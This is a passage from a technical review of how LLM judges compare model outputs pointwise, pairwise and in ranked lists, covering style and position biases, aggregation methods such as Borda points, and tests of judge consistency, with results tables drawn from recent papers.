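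*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes a fair test on ordinary answers, because the pointwise judges used the mean of their score distribution instead of the printed score. On 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, all four judges were still more accurate when comparing. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 75.7% to 88.0%, and GPT-4o from 90.2% to 93.9%. So using the mean doesn't remove all of comparison's advantage, although only a few points remain for the strongest judge. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained 17 points from comparing, but the pointwise judge there used printed scores, which probably made it look worse than it had to.

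Small judges are less predictable. Llama-3.1-8B was 12.6 points less accurate on MT-Bench when it compared two responses than when it scored each separately. Wang and colleagues found that scoring also worked better for this model on RewardBench. Heavy position bias may partly explain this, but adding the probabilities from both presentation orders didn't close the gap.

Weakness alone doesn't explain this result, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a weak judge by current standards and gained 12 points on the chat pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes two more cases where modest models did better by comparing. In one, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions, and its comparisons correlated at 0.40 with the true difficulty, against 0.18 for its direct estimates. In the other, mid-sized open models ranked search results over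 10% better on average by comparing documents in pairs. A team using a small judge should test both protocols, because the model's size doesn't reliably predict which will work better.

None of these tests focused on nearly equal answers, but *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on a training method, grouped its pairs by the size of the quality gap. It reports that comparing had 4.5 times less noise than scoring, even on the closest pairs. That ratio mostly reflects how poor the scores were, since they had almost no relation to expert judgments (an R² of 0.003). Accuracy is a better measure of the comparisons, and it was only 55.1% on the closest pairs, so the judge may have been doing little better than guessing. With 864 comparisons of 288 pairs, the standard error is between 1.7 and 2.9 points, depending on how alike the repeated verdicts were.

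Comparing can also improve a result without ordering the answers better. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) checked LLM reviews of papers against human scores. Comparisons had an advantage, but it came from where the scores fell on the scale, and it disappeared once the researchers evaluated each method at its own base rate. That kind of advantage helps a team decide which papers pass a fixed bar, but not which of two checkpoints is better.

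### How comparison magnifies irrelevant differences

The main objection to pairwise judging is that it makes differences in style easier to see, along with differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with "distractors", features that are irrelevant to the stated criterion but that a judge might like. The three distractors were an assertive tone, long and complicated wording, and flattery. The judges were two small and two large open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and each pairwise verdict combined the probabilities from both orders of the pair.

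In the first experiment, the two answers were equally good by design. Each prompt had a question and three formatting rules that a program could check. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three, then a second version with a distractor added. The judges were told to consider only the formatting rules. With pointwise scoring, they gave the two versions the same score 85–93% of the time. When they compared the versions side by side, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time and tended to favour the version with the distractor.

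The second experiment used MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had o3-mini rewrite the losing answer with one of the distractors, and had the pair judged again. They told o3-mini to keep the facts and figures unchanged, including any errors. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% with absolute scores. The gap was large for all four judges, and the 70-billion-parameter models were no less susceptible than the 3-billion ones.

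A low flip rate doesn't prove good judgment. A judge that gave nearly every answer a 7 would rarely flip, and would also score equal answers as ties, without assessing any of them. The third experiment partly addresses this concern. The judges had to choose between an answer that followed all the formatting rules and one that broke one, two or three of them. Judges usually picked the better answer under both protocols. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of absolute scoring hardly changed. So the scores did reflect quality. But a broken formatting rule is easy to check, and two late checkpoints will rarely differ so plainly.

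Scoring may also be less robust for a team that breaks ties with the mean score. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as weighted by probability, but such means almost never tie exactly, so the high tie rates probably come from rounding. Unrounded means would have picked a winner in most of those pairs, and the distractor could have determined the winner.

The 35% figure also needs some caution. The three distractors had almost the same effect on pairwise verdicts, with average flip rates of 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. Assertiveness, long words and flattery are unlikely to sway judges equally. A simpler explanation is that part of the effect came from the rewriting itself. o3-mini writes more fluently than some of the older models whose answers it edited, so the judge may have been responding to a real improvement in clarity.

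Distractors can also change how models rank. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking but less in the ranking based on absolute scores.

### Assessing each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues found a similar weakness using LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. All five judges they tested under both protocols were more accurate when they scored the answers separately than when they compared them side by side.

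The researchers then asked a pairwise judge to explain its verdicts, and they read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly identified what was wrong with the worse answer but still picked it. One instruction asked for a witty headline summarising an article about spinach and intelligence. The judge noted that one headline was exaggerated but chose it, apparently because it was more engaging.

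The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. In a final call, the judge sees both answers and both assessments and decides which answer is better. The table gives the accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Scoring alone | Ordinary comparison | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
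| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

The weaker judges' gain comes from writing the assessments separately. In a control version, the judge wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 37.6%. For GPT-4o, the control did exactly as well as PREPAIR. On MT-Bench, where ordinary comparison already works well, PREPAIR made little difference to two judges and lowered the accuracy of the other two by about three points.

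*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) independently confirms this pattern in a test of 15 judging methods with 25 open models on four datasets. PREPAIR had the best average accuracy, 67.9% against 66.2% for a plain comparison, but nearly all of the gain came from the adversarial pairs, where it added 8.3 points. On a set of summaries written to detailed instructions, it lost 2.2 points. PREPAIR helped weak judges most, and it ranked only seventh in accuracy when each method was used with the judge that suited it best.

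They also tested nearly the opposite approach, in which the judge lists the fine-grained differences between the two answers before deciding. This lowered average accuracy to 62.9%. A judge that has just listed every difference may give too much weight to the small ones. Teams comparing checkpoints therefore have a reason to avoid prompts that ask the judge to look for subtle differences, unless a test on labelled pairs shows that they help.

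PREPAIR needs fewer assessments than it might seem when there are several candidates, because each answer's assessment can be reused in every comparison that includes that answer. Five checkpoints and 800 prompts need 4,000 assessments, however many pairs the team compares.

### Planted distractors and real checkpoints

The distractors in these experiments are much stronger than most differences between sibling checkpoints. A few hundred more training steps will not usually turn a plain answer into one that leaves "no room for doubt", the phrase used in Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting prompt. Many differences between siblings also change direction from prompt to prompt. If one checkpoint's answers are longer on some prompts and shorter on others, a judge that likes long answers adds noise but favours neither checkpoint.

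The experiments are a better model of one-sided drift, where one checkpoint writes longer answers, uses more bullet points or sounds more certain on most prompts. Such drift is a realistic worry when a judge supplied the training reward.

Even weak drift can decide a close contest. Suppose the judge in the running example is right on every prompt, except where the runner-up's style flips one of the best checkpoint's 440 wins. If 35% of those wins flip under pairwise judging, as with Tripathi and colleagues' distractors, the runner-up wins by 514 to 286. Drift with a quarter of that effect would flip about 9% and leave the checkpoints tied at 400 each. If the effect on absolute scores were also a quarter as large, about 2% of verdicts would flip and the best checkpoint would still win by 430 to 370.

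However, scoring answers separately isn't always safer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, people gave denser answers higher ratings when scoring them separately, but preferred the more accurate answer when comparing two. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most pairwise LLM judges favour English answers regardless of correctness. They cite earlier work showing that pointwise judges also give lower scores to answers in less widely used languages.

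The closest case to sibling checkpoints is in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compared configurations of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, with GPT-5.1 writing every answer. The broad tiers stayed the same when the judging protocol changed, but the fine ranking did not. A team choosing between late checkpoints depends on the fine ranking, and disagreement between protocols doesn't show which one is right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for the typical case, in which comparisons look decisive while the average scores are practically equal. Either the comparisons detect a real difference that the scores miss, or they respond to something irrelevant.

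A team can investigate this in its own answers by first checking whether the checkpoints differ in average length, formatting or tone. If one writes longer answers, the team can recompute the win rate using only prompts where the two answers are about equally long. Some standard corrections are too crude for comparing nearly equal checkpoints. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20%, which would leave most pairs of answers from such checkpoints unchanged.

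The team can check this more directly by repeating the planted-distractor experiment at a realistic strength. It takes a sample of prompts that the runner-up lost, edits the runner-up's answers to exaggerate the observed drift slightly, for example by adding a few bullet points, and judges the pairs again in both orders. It should make the edits with a script or by hand where possible, because a rewriting model might also improve the answers. If several per cent of the verdicts flip, formatting alone could explain a 55% win rate.

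## Listwise ranking: judging several answers at once

A pairwise judge has to compare ten pairs to rank five answers. A listwise judge reads all five in one prompt and returns a single ranking. It can weigh each answer against all the others, but an answer's rank can then depend on which other answers are in the prompt and where they appear.

### From ranks to points

The prompt contains the question, all the answers under neutral labels, the criteria and the required format. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank seven answers from best to worst, break ties at random and return only the letters in order. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked only for the best of three answers, with a tie as an option, which shortens the output but doesn't rank the remaining answers.

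Because position can affect the result, a team should repeat the call with the answers shuffled, then map the letters back to the checkpoints. Suppose a judge ranks the answers of five checkpoints three times, with these invented results:

| Order in the prompt | Judge's ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | A C B D E | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D E A C B | C D A B E | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
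| B E C D A | C A B E D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 3.00 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The five columns on the right show Borda points, which come from a voting method. With n answers, the answer in place r gets n − r points, so here the top answer gets 4 and the last gets 0.

A ranking of five answers implies ten pairwise verdicts, and an answer's points equal the number of verdicts it wins. The first ranking is A, C, B, D, E, so A wins four verdicts, C three, B two, D one and E none. Over the three rankings, C beats A twice and loses to it once. The average over the shuffles favours C, but a team that had made only the first call would have preferred A, which also came first in the prompt.

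Repeating this for 800 prompts gives each checkpoint an average number of points and each pair of checkpoints an implied win rate. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes two other ways to combine the lists. One is to average the ranks, which gives the same order as Borda points when every list is complete. The other is Copeland's method, which scores each candidate by its pairwise wins minus its losses. In the example, if the majority of the three lists decides each pair, C scores +4, A +2, B 0, D −2 and E −4, so the order is the same.

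### What an order leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Five answers that deserve 8.2, 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 and 7.8 get the same points as five that deserve 9, 8, 5, 3 and 1. Over many prompts, slightly better phrasing on one question can therefore cancel out a serious error on another. A plain pairwise verdict has the same weakness, but it allows ties. A complete ranking has to put equal answers in some order, and a judge that is supposed to break ties at random may break them by position or length.

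A list also can't contain a cycle, because each answer has only one place in it. In separate comparisons, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With the usual rule for combining the verdicts from the two orders of each pair, Wang and colleagues found such contradictions in about 2% of triples of MT-Bench answers for GPT-4o, and in over 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge with inconsistent preferences will still produce a list without cycles, so the absence of cycles is no evidence of a better judge.

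Shuffling can reveal the contradiction again. If three shuffles give the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, then A beats B in two of them, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. All three answers get the same Borda points, which is sensible when the judge has no stable order.

### Asking for the order directly

Wang and colleagues tested two listwise prompts with GPT-4o. With the first, the judge ranked the answers directly. With the second, it first wrote a verdict on every pair of answers (21 verdicts for seven answers), without explanations, and then produced a ranking that took those verdicts into account. They then broke each ranking into pairs and measured how often the judge had ranked the better answer higher.

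| Dataset | Answers per prompt | Order after pairwise verdicts | Order directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 7 | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 83.7% | 86.8% |

Ranking the answers directly was more accurate on all three datasets than giving pairwise verdicts first. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairwise verdicts act like written reasoning, which narrows the judge's distribution. Alternatively, the judge may give many quick verdicts, some of them wrong, and then fit the list to them.

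The Nectar figures differ from the others because the researchers discarded the GPT-4 rankings that came with the dataset and had GPT-4o label the answers by comparing them in pairs. The 86.1% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4o's lists agreed with its own pairwise verdicts. The two protocols mostly lead to the same order, but that order could still be wrong.

RM-Bench is the most relevant of the three for comparing close checkpoints, because it is designed to test sensitivity to subtle differences in content and resistance to differences in style. Each prompt has three better and three worse answers, written in styles that vary in length and formatting. Accuracy was 17 points lower than on MT-Bench, though still well above chance. There were no pointwise or pairwise runs on RM-Bench for comparison, so the drop may have nothing to do with judging answers in lists.

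Reading the judge's probabilities matters less for lists than for scores. Wang and colleagues used the probability of each letter at each place in the list to estimate how strongly the judge preferred one answer to another. This changed the accuracy of the direct order by less than a point on each dataset. With single scores, most of the gain came from breaking ties, and a list has no ties. The probabilities do still make the judge's confidence more informative.

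### Do lists beat scores?

On MT-Bench, the accuracies of all three protocols are comparable. GPT-4o reached 86.8% with a direct list and 87.3% with its best pairwise method. With pointwise scoring, the mean of its score distribution reached 83.2% on the nine-point scale without written reasoning and 84.8% on the 99-point scale with it. With 1,132 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the list and the pairwise method are indistinguishable. Both are two to four points more accurate than pointwise scoring. Wang and colleagues recommend direct lists as an efficient alternative to pairwise ranking for large judges, but they didn't test lists with small judges.

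The best challenge to the claim that lists beat scores comes from research on search engines. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) had four models judge how relevant documents were to a query, which is a different task from judging the quality of model answers. Earlier studies had found lists better, but many had compared them with yes-or-no scores. *Likert or Not* gave the pointwise judge a scale of up to 11 points. It measured the results by NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten and reaches 1 for a perfect order.

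Averaged over the ten public datasets, GPT-4o scored 0.527 with two-point scoring, 0.571 with 11-point scoring and 0.585 when ranking lists. The finer scale closed about three-quarters of the gap between two-point scoring and listwise ranking. Across all four models, listwise ranking was significantly better than 11-point scoring in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and all nine came from the same three datasets. Pointwise scoring could probably have done better if the researchers had used the mean score instead of the most likely one.

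Godfrey and colleagues found more support for lists on two new private datasets of tax and accounting questions, which they built to rule out the possibility that the models had seen the test data in training. Lists were significantly better in every test but one, although the advantage was slim for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers point out that memorised data can make two methods look more alike than they are, since both tend towards the right answer. Late checkpoints write new answers that no judge has memorised, so the private results may be the better guide. But search results range from useless to excellent, and a method that sorts those well may not separate nearly equal answers.

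Godfrey and colleagues also asked for a score from 0 to 10 next to each place in the list, which would show the gaps that a ranking omits. For GPT-4o, this made the order only slightly worse. The scores distinguished relevant from irrelevant documents significantly better than separate pointwise scores did in 10 of the 40 combinations, and significantly worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure. A team that wants to know whether its best checkpoint is good enough to release should therefore score the answers separately, even if it uses lists to choose the checkpoint.

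### Position effects and how to shuffle

The direct order was the most accurate in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it also had the most position bias. They measured this bias as the correlation between how much earlier one answer appeared than another and how the judge ordered the two. On Nectar, the correlation was 0.118 for the direct order and 0.092 for the list that followed pairwise verdicts. GPT-4o favoured earlier answers with every prompt. These correlations are weak, but a small bias matters more when the answers are close. Shi and colleagues, who tested 15 judges mostly on pairs, found that answer length had only a weak effect on position bias.

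Shuffling the answers reduces the problem more than repeating the same call does. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*. For each of 300 prompts, a judge had to pick the most factually reliable of four answers. The table compares a single call with seven calls that keep the answers in the same order and seven that put them in different orders.

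| Judge | One call | Seven calls, same order | Seven calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.4 reached its full gain with three orders, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved more slowly. Huang and colleagues report higher final figures of 91.3% and 89.7%, but these combine three runs of seven calls, or 21 calls in total, compared with one for the baseline. Even with the extra calls, Claude's improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

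Their judge gave each answer a rank and a score from 0 to 100, and the main method combined the two with some smaller signals. Using only the Borda points from the ranks gave 89.0% for GPT-5.4 and 88.0% for Claude, while using only the scores gave 88.7% and 87.0%. The differences are one and three prompts out of 300, so the choice between ranks and scores hardly matters once the judge sees the answers together in one prompt.

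Five answers can be ordered in 120 ways, but a team doesn't need to try them all. Shi and colleagues use as many orders as there are answers, so that each answer takes each position once. The easiest way to arrange this is to rotate the list, moving the first answer to the end each time. But if the list starts as A B C D E, A comes before B in four of the five rotations, which gives A an unfair advantage over B if the judge favours earlier answers.

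Using one random order and its exact reverse takes fewer judge calls. Every pair then appears in both orders, and every answer has an average position of 3. The middle answer stays in the middle, however, so the team should draw a new random order for each prompt. As with pairs, using a single random order per prompt takes even fewer calls but gives noisier results.

Balanced orders don't remove the effect of position entirely. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that when a judge sometimes picks a position regardless of content, the candidates' shares move closer to equality. Suppose the judge ranks five answers purely by position in a fifth of its lists. With balanced shuffles, every checkpoint averages 2 points in those lists, and the gaps between checkpoints shrink by a fifth. The expected order stays the same, but a small real lead becomes harder to detect.

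### Longer answers and longer lists

Five answers of 500 tokens each make a short prompt for a current judge, but a list of long reports makes a much longer one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, whose listwise task uses 41 topics with four scientific surveys each. Experts ranked the four surveys separately for structure and content. The surveys average 28,758 tokens, so a list of four runs to about 115,000. The table gives the share of pairs that each judge ordered as the experts did, with and without a rubric.

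| Judge | Structure, no rubric | Structure, rubric | Content, no rubric | Content, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 71% | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 63% | 78% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 73% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 72% | 33% | 20% |

Some judges did fairly well, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. The rubric helped three of the four judges assess structure but made all four worse at assessing content. A tie counts as wrong unless the experts also tied, so GPT-5.2's figures below 50% don't necessarily mean it preferred the worse surveys. Longer reasoning didn't help. Without a rubric, Qwen3-32B fell from 57% to 39% on structure and from 62% to 46% on content when it used its thinking mode.

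These results show that a judge that is reliable on short answers needs to be tested again on long ones before it ranks them, with the same rubric the team plans to use. They don't show that scoring long answers one at a time would work better, since LongJudgeBench uses only one protocol for each dataset.

Having many answers to rank can also be a problem. Search engines often have to rank a hundred documents, and the usual solution is a sliding window, which Long, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information*. The judge ranks a small group at the bottom of the list, then an overlapping group slightly higher up, and so on, so good documents rise a few places at a time. The result depends on the starting order, and the calls have to run one after another. Long and colleagues propose comparing each document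 with one shared reference text instead, which keeps the calls independent. A team with only a handful of checkpoints needs neither method.

### When another candidate changes the order

Unlike a pointwise score, an answer's place in a list can depend on which other answers are ranked with it. If a judge ranks C above A, adding another answer shouldn't reverse them. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) tested older models on questions with four options and found that removing one option often changed how they ordered the other three. The change was largest when the removed option was the correct one. When the models were asked to rank from worst to best instead, fewer than 45% of their lists were exact reversals of the originals.

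More recent evidence suggests that the effect is strongest when the choice is close. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a model that sorts customers' messages by intent. Adding an unrelated or loosely similar option changed the model's top choice on 5–6% of all messages, but on 14–16% of the contested ones. Adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed it on 15% of all messages and 31% of the contested ones, though in some of those cases the model may simply have ranked the paraphrase first. Sorting messages is also very different from judging answers, but late checkpoints often produce contested choices and near-copies.

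*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested whether a near-copy of answer A, when added to a choice between A and B, takes its votes mainly from A. Four LLM judges chose the best answer. Comparing results within the same prompt removed much of the apparent effect, but two of the judges still showed a smaller one.

Vote-splitting can mislead a team that asks the judge only for the best answer. Suppose the judge prefers A to B on 60% of prompts, and the team adds a near-copy of A from the same training run. A and its copy might each come first on 30% of prompts, which leaves B ahead with 40%. A full ranking avoids this because it still ranks A above B on 60% of prompts.

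With Borda points, which of two answers scores higher can depend on the other answers in the list, even when those answers don't change how the judge orders the two. If three lists contain only A and C, and two of them rank C first, C wins by 2 points to 1. If two more answers, X and Y, are added and the lists become C A X Y, C A X Y and A X Y C, A wins by 7 points to 6, although each list still ranks A and C in the same order as before.

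The points carry some information, since two checkpoints that finish three places apart probably differ more in quality than two that finish next to each other. But the number of places between them also depends on which other checkpoints the team included. To decide between two finalists, it is safer to count how often each ranked above the other and ignore the rest of the list.

The team can measure how much the judge's ranking depends on the other candidates. It takes about a hundred prompts, removes the weakest checkpoint's answer from each list, and counts how often the top two change places. Some changes will be noise, so it should also rerun the complete lists and count the changes there. If removing an answer causes clearly more changes than rerunning does, the team should settle the set of candidates before judging starts. It would then have to rank every list again if it added a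 checkpoint later.

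## Consistency: equal answers, repeated runs and contradictory verdicts

A team can test a judge's consistency without any reference labels, because it only has to check the judge's verdicts against each other. There are four kinds:

| Kind of consistency | Test |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answers get equal treatment | Give the judge two identical answers, then two that say the same thing in different words |
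| The same input gets the same verdict | Repeat the call without changing anything |
| The order of the answers doesn't matter | Swap the answers and judge them again |
| The verdicts fit together | Look for circular preferences, and for scores that disagree with comparisons |

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another, and some remedies improve one kind of consistency at the expense of another.

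### One correct amount, phrased three ways

Suppose the prompt is "A jacket costs $80. What does it cost with 25% off?" and three checkpoints answer "$60", "Sixty dollars" and "The jacket costs $60 with the discount". If the only criterion is correctness, the three answers are equal.

When three answers are equally good, a pointwise judge can give them equal scores, but it may still give 8, 7 and 9 because it assesses each answer in a separate call. A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie has to pick a winner for each pair, and a judge that must produce a strict ranking has to put all three in order. Breaking tied scores with the mean of the judgment distribution also imposes an order on equal answers.

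When a judge picks winners between equivalent answers, its choices can add up to a lead for a checkpoint that is no better. Suppose 100 of the 800 test prompts have equivalent answers, one checkpoint always writes full sentences, and the judge is biased toward them. That checkpoint wins all 100 and, if the other 700 prompts split evenly, wins 450 to 350 overall, or 56% of the prompts.

The simplest test shows a judge two identical answers and allows it to call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "dark current" for a judge's tendency to name a winner anyway, after the current that a light sensor produces in the dark. On 102 pairs of identical answers, two Qwen judges never named a winner with either a neutral or a strict prompt. A gpt-oss model named a winner on two of the 102 pairs.

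Passing this test doesn't mean that a judge treats differently worded answers alike. In a smaller experiment, the researchers wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. All three judges had tied on every pair of identical, non-blank answers, but they behaved very differently here:

| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders |
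|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Swapping the order would turn nearly all of Llama's verdicts into ties but would not remove the 27 stable preferences of Qwen2.5-14B. Those preferences may come from a bias or from a real difference between the answers that the requirements didn't cover. Usami and colleagues likewise note of their own design that only exact copies guarantee there is nothing to prefer.

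A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming any winners among these pairs of equivalent answers, but it also made the judge miss more real differences. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge picked the better answer 94% of the time with the original prompt and 50% with the strict one. Most of the drop came from the judge declaring ties. A team that tunes its prompt until equivalent answers tie should also check that slightly better answers still win.

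### Two samples from the same checkpoint

Before comparing checkpoints, a team can run a control by drawing two answers to each prompt from the same checkpoint, with the same settings, and randomly assigning one to group 1 and the other to group 2. The judge then compares the groups as if they came from different checkpoints. Neither group is better, so the expected win rate is 50%, counting ties as half a win. With 800 prompts and no ties, 95% of such controls would give a win rate between about 46.5% and 53.5% by chance alone.

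A result of 60% points to a fault in the procedure. The script may always show group 1 first to a judge that favours the first answer, or the script may cut off long answers in only one group. The team can also put group 1 first on purpose, so that the win rate directly measures the judge's preference for the first position.

The control also shows how often the judge names a winner when the checkpoints are identical. If it does so on 90% of prompts, a 90% share of decisive verdicts between the two candidate checkpoints is no evidence that they differ. The verdicts in the control aren't necessarily mistakes, because a checkpoint can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a good judge should prefer the correct answer.

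A win rate near 50% doesn't rule out a style bias. A preference for long answers, for example, helps both groups equally, since they contain the same mix of lengths. The bias affects the win rate only when the judge compares checkpoints whose answers differ in style.

### Repeating the same call

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A pair's flip rate, the share of its verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most pairs were stable, but 28% had flip rates above 20%. Because the answers were presented in random order, these figures mix the effect of order with the judge's own randomness.

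A majority vote over 11 repeats matched the majority over all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the least stable pairs needed 15 repeats. Repeating the comparison identifies the verdict the judge gives most often, but that verdict may still be wrong. Replacing the prompt with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Reliability without Validity* measured how well judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts at temperature 0. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs with objectively correct labels. High agreement doesn't rule out position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement on MT-Bench, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

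### Swapping the order

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often judges gave the same result after the two answers were swapped, and found that most judges favoured the first answer. The order-flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap, whereas position bias measures whether those changes favour one position overall. In *Reliability without Validity*, Minimax M2.7 picked the first answer 48–52% of the time on MT-Bench, but its verdict changed on 18% of pairs. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

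Shi and colleagues found that judges are most consistent when one answer is clearly better. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o kept its verdict on 76% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. With three answers, it picked the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 70% with pairs to 34% with three answers. The listwise test is stricter, though, because all three verdicts have to agree. In both pairwise and listwise judging, consistency was lowest where the candidates' win rates were closest to an even split.

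Part of that pattern follows from how they measured the quality gap. They calculated it from the judge's own win rates and counted every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge flips on 60% of pairs, even a candidate that wins all the remaining pairs gets a win rate of only 70%, or 20 points above an even split. Frequent flips therefore make the measured gap small, whatever the real gap is.

Feng and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the gap between answers by changing which models wrote them. For each of 650 questions, they took six answers from models of very different ability and another six all from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared all 15 pairs in each set, in both orders. The table shows how often the two verdicts on a pair disagreed, including cases where only one was a tie.

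| Judge | Answers from six unequal models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

All 13 judge models were less consistent when both answers came from the same model. The same-checkpoint control has this setup, and teams face a similar situation late in training. People were also less consistent, but their results are only roughly comparable with the judge models'. The human test used only 50 questions, and a different person judged each order, so it measures disagreement between people.

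Having the judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair reduced the disagreements by 16%. This adds little work when comparing checkpoints.

Judges from 2026 do not all become less consistent on harder tests. *Reliability without Validity* compared the order-flip rates of 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The average rose from 9.9% to 17.3%, but the judges differed widely:

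| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

The study turned off or restricted built-in reasoning, so these judges might do better in normal use. But in JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is correct and the other isn't, so the difficulty is finding the error. A judge that finds it has a good reason to give the same verdict in both orders. When two late checkpoints give answers that are both correct and about equally good, there is no error to find, so the low flip rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 may not carry over. A team should measure flip rates again on its own checkpoints' answers.

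### When scores and comparisons disagree

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues study two ways that verdicts can fail to fit together. A conflict occurs when the scores of two answers don't match the direct comparison between them. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs where this happens. Intransitivity occurs in either of two cases:

- The judge prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C.
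- The judge ties A with B and B with C, but names a winner between A and C.

The non-transitivity ratio is the share of answer sets of a given size that contain at least one such contradiction.

The researchers took 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 from ArenaHard, a collection of difficult user requests. The answers came from models ranging from GPT-4o to Alpaca-13B, an early open model. They used 10,800 pairs to measure conflicts. To measure intransitivity, they used 43,200 pairwise relations for sets of four answers and 50,400 for sets of five. The main judges were three Llama models and GPT-4o, and further tests covered GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Qwen and Gemma families.

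The baseline used whole-number scores from 1 to 5. It ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. The remedy for scores is to take the mean score on a finer scale, such as 100 points, and convert it back to the original scale. Comparisons have two remedies. One adds the judge's probabilities for each verdict, including a tie, across the two orders. The other keeps the verdict from the order that gives the text lower perplexity, meaning that the text is more predictable to the judge. The table shows the results for mean scores and added probabilities, with intransitivity measured in sets of five.

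| Judge | Conflicts, baseline | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Intransitivity, baseline | Intransitivity, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

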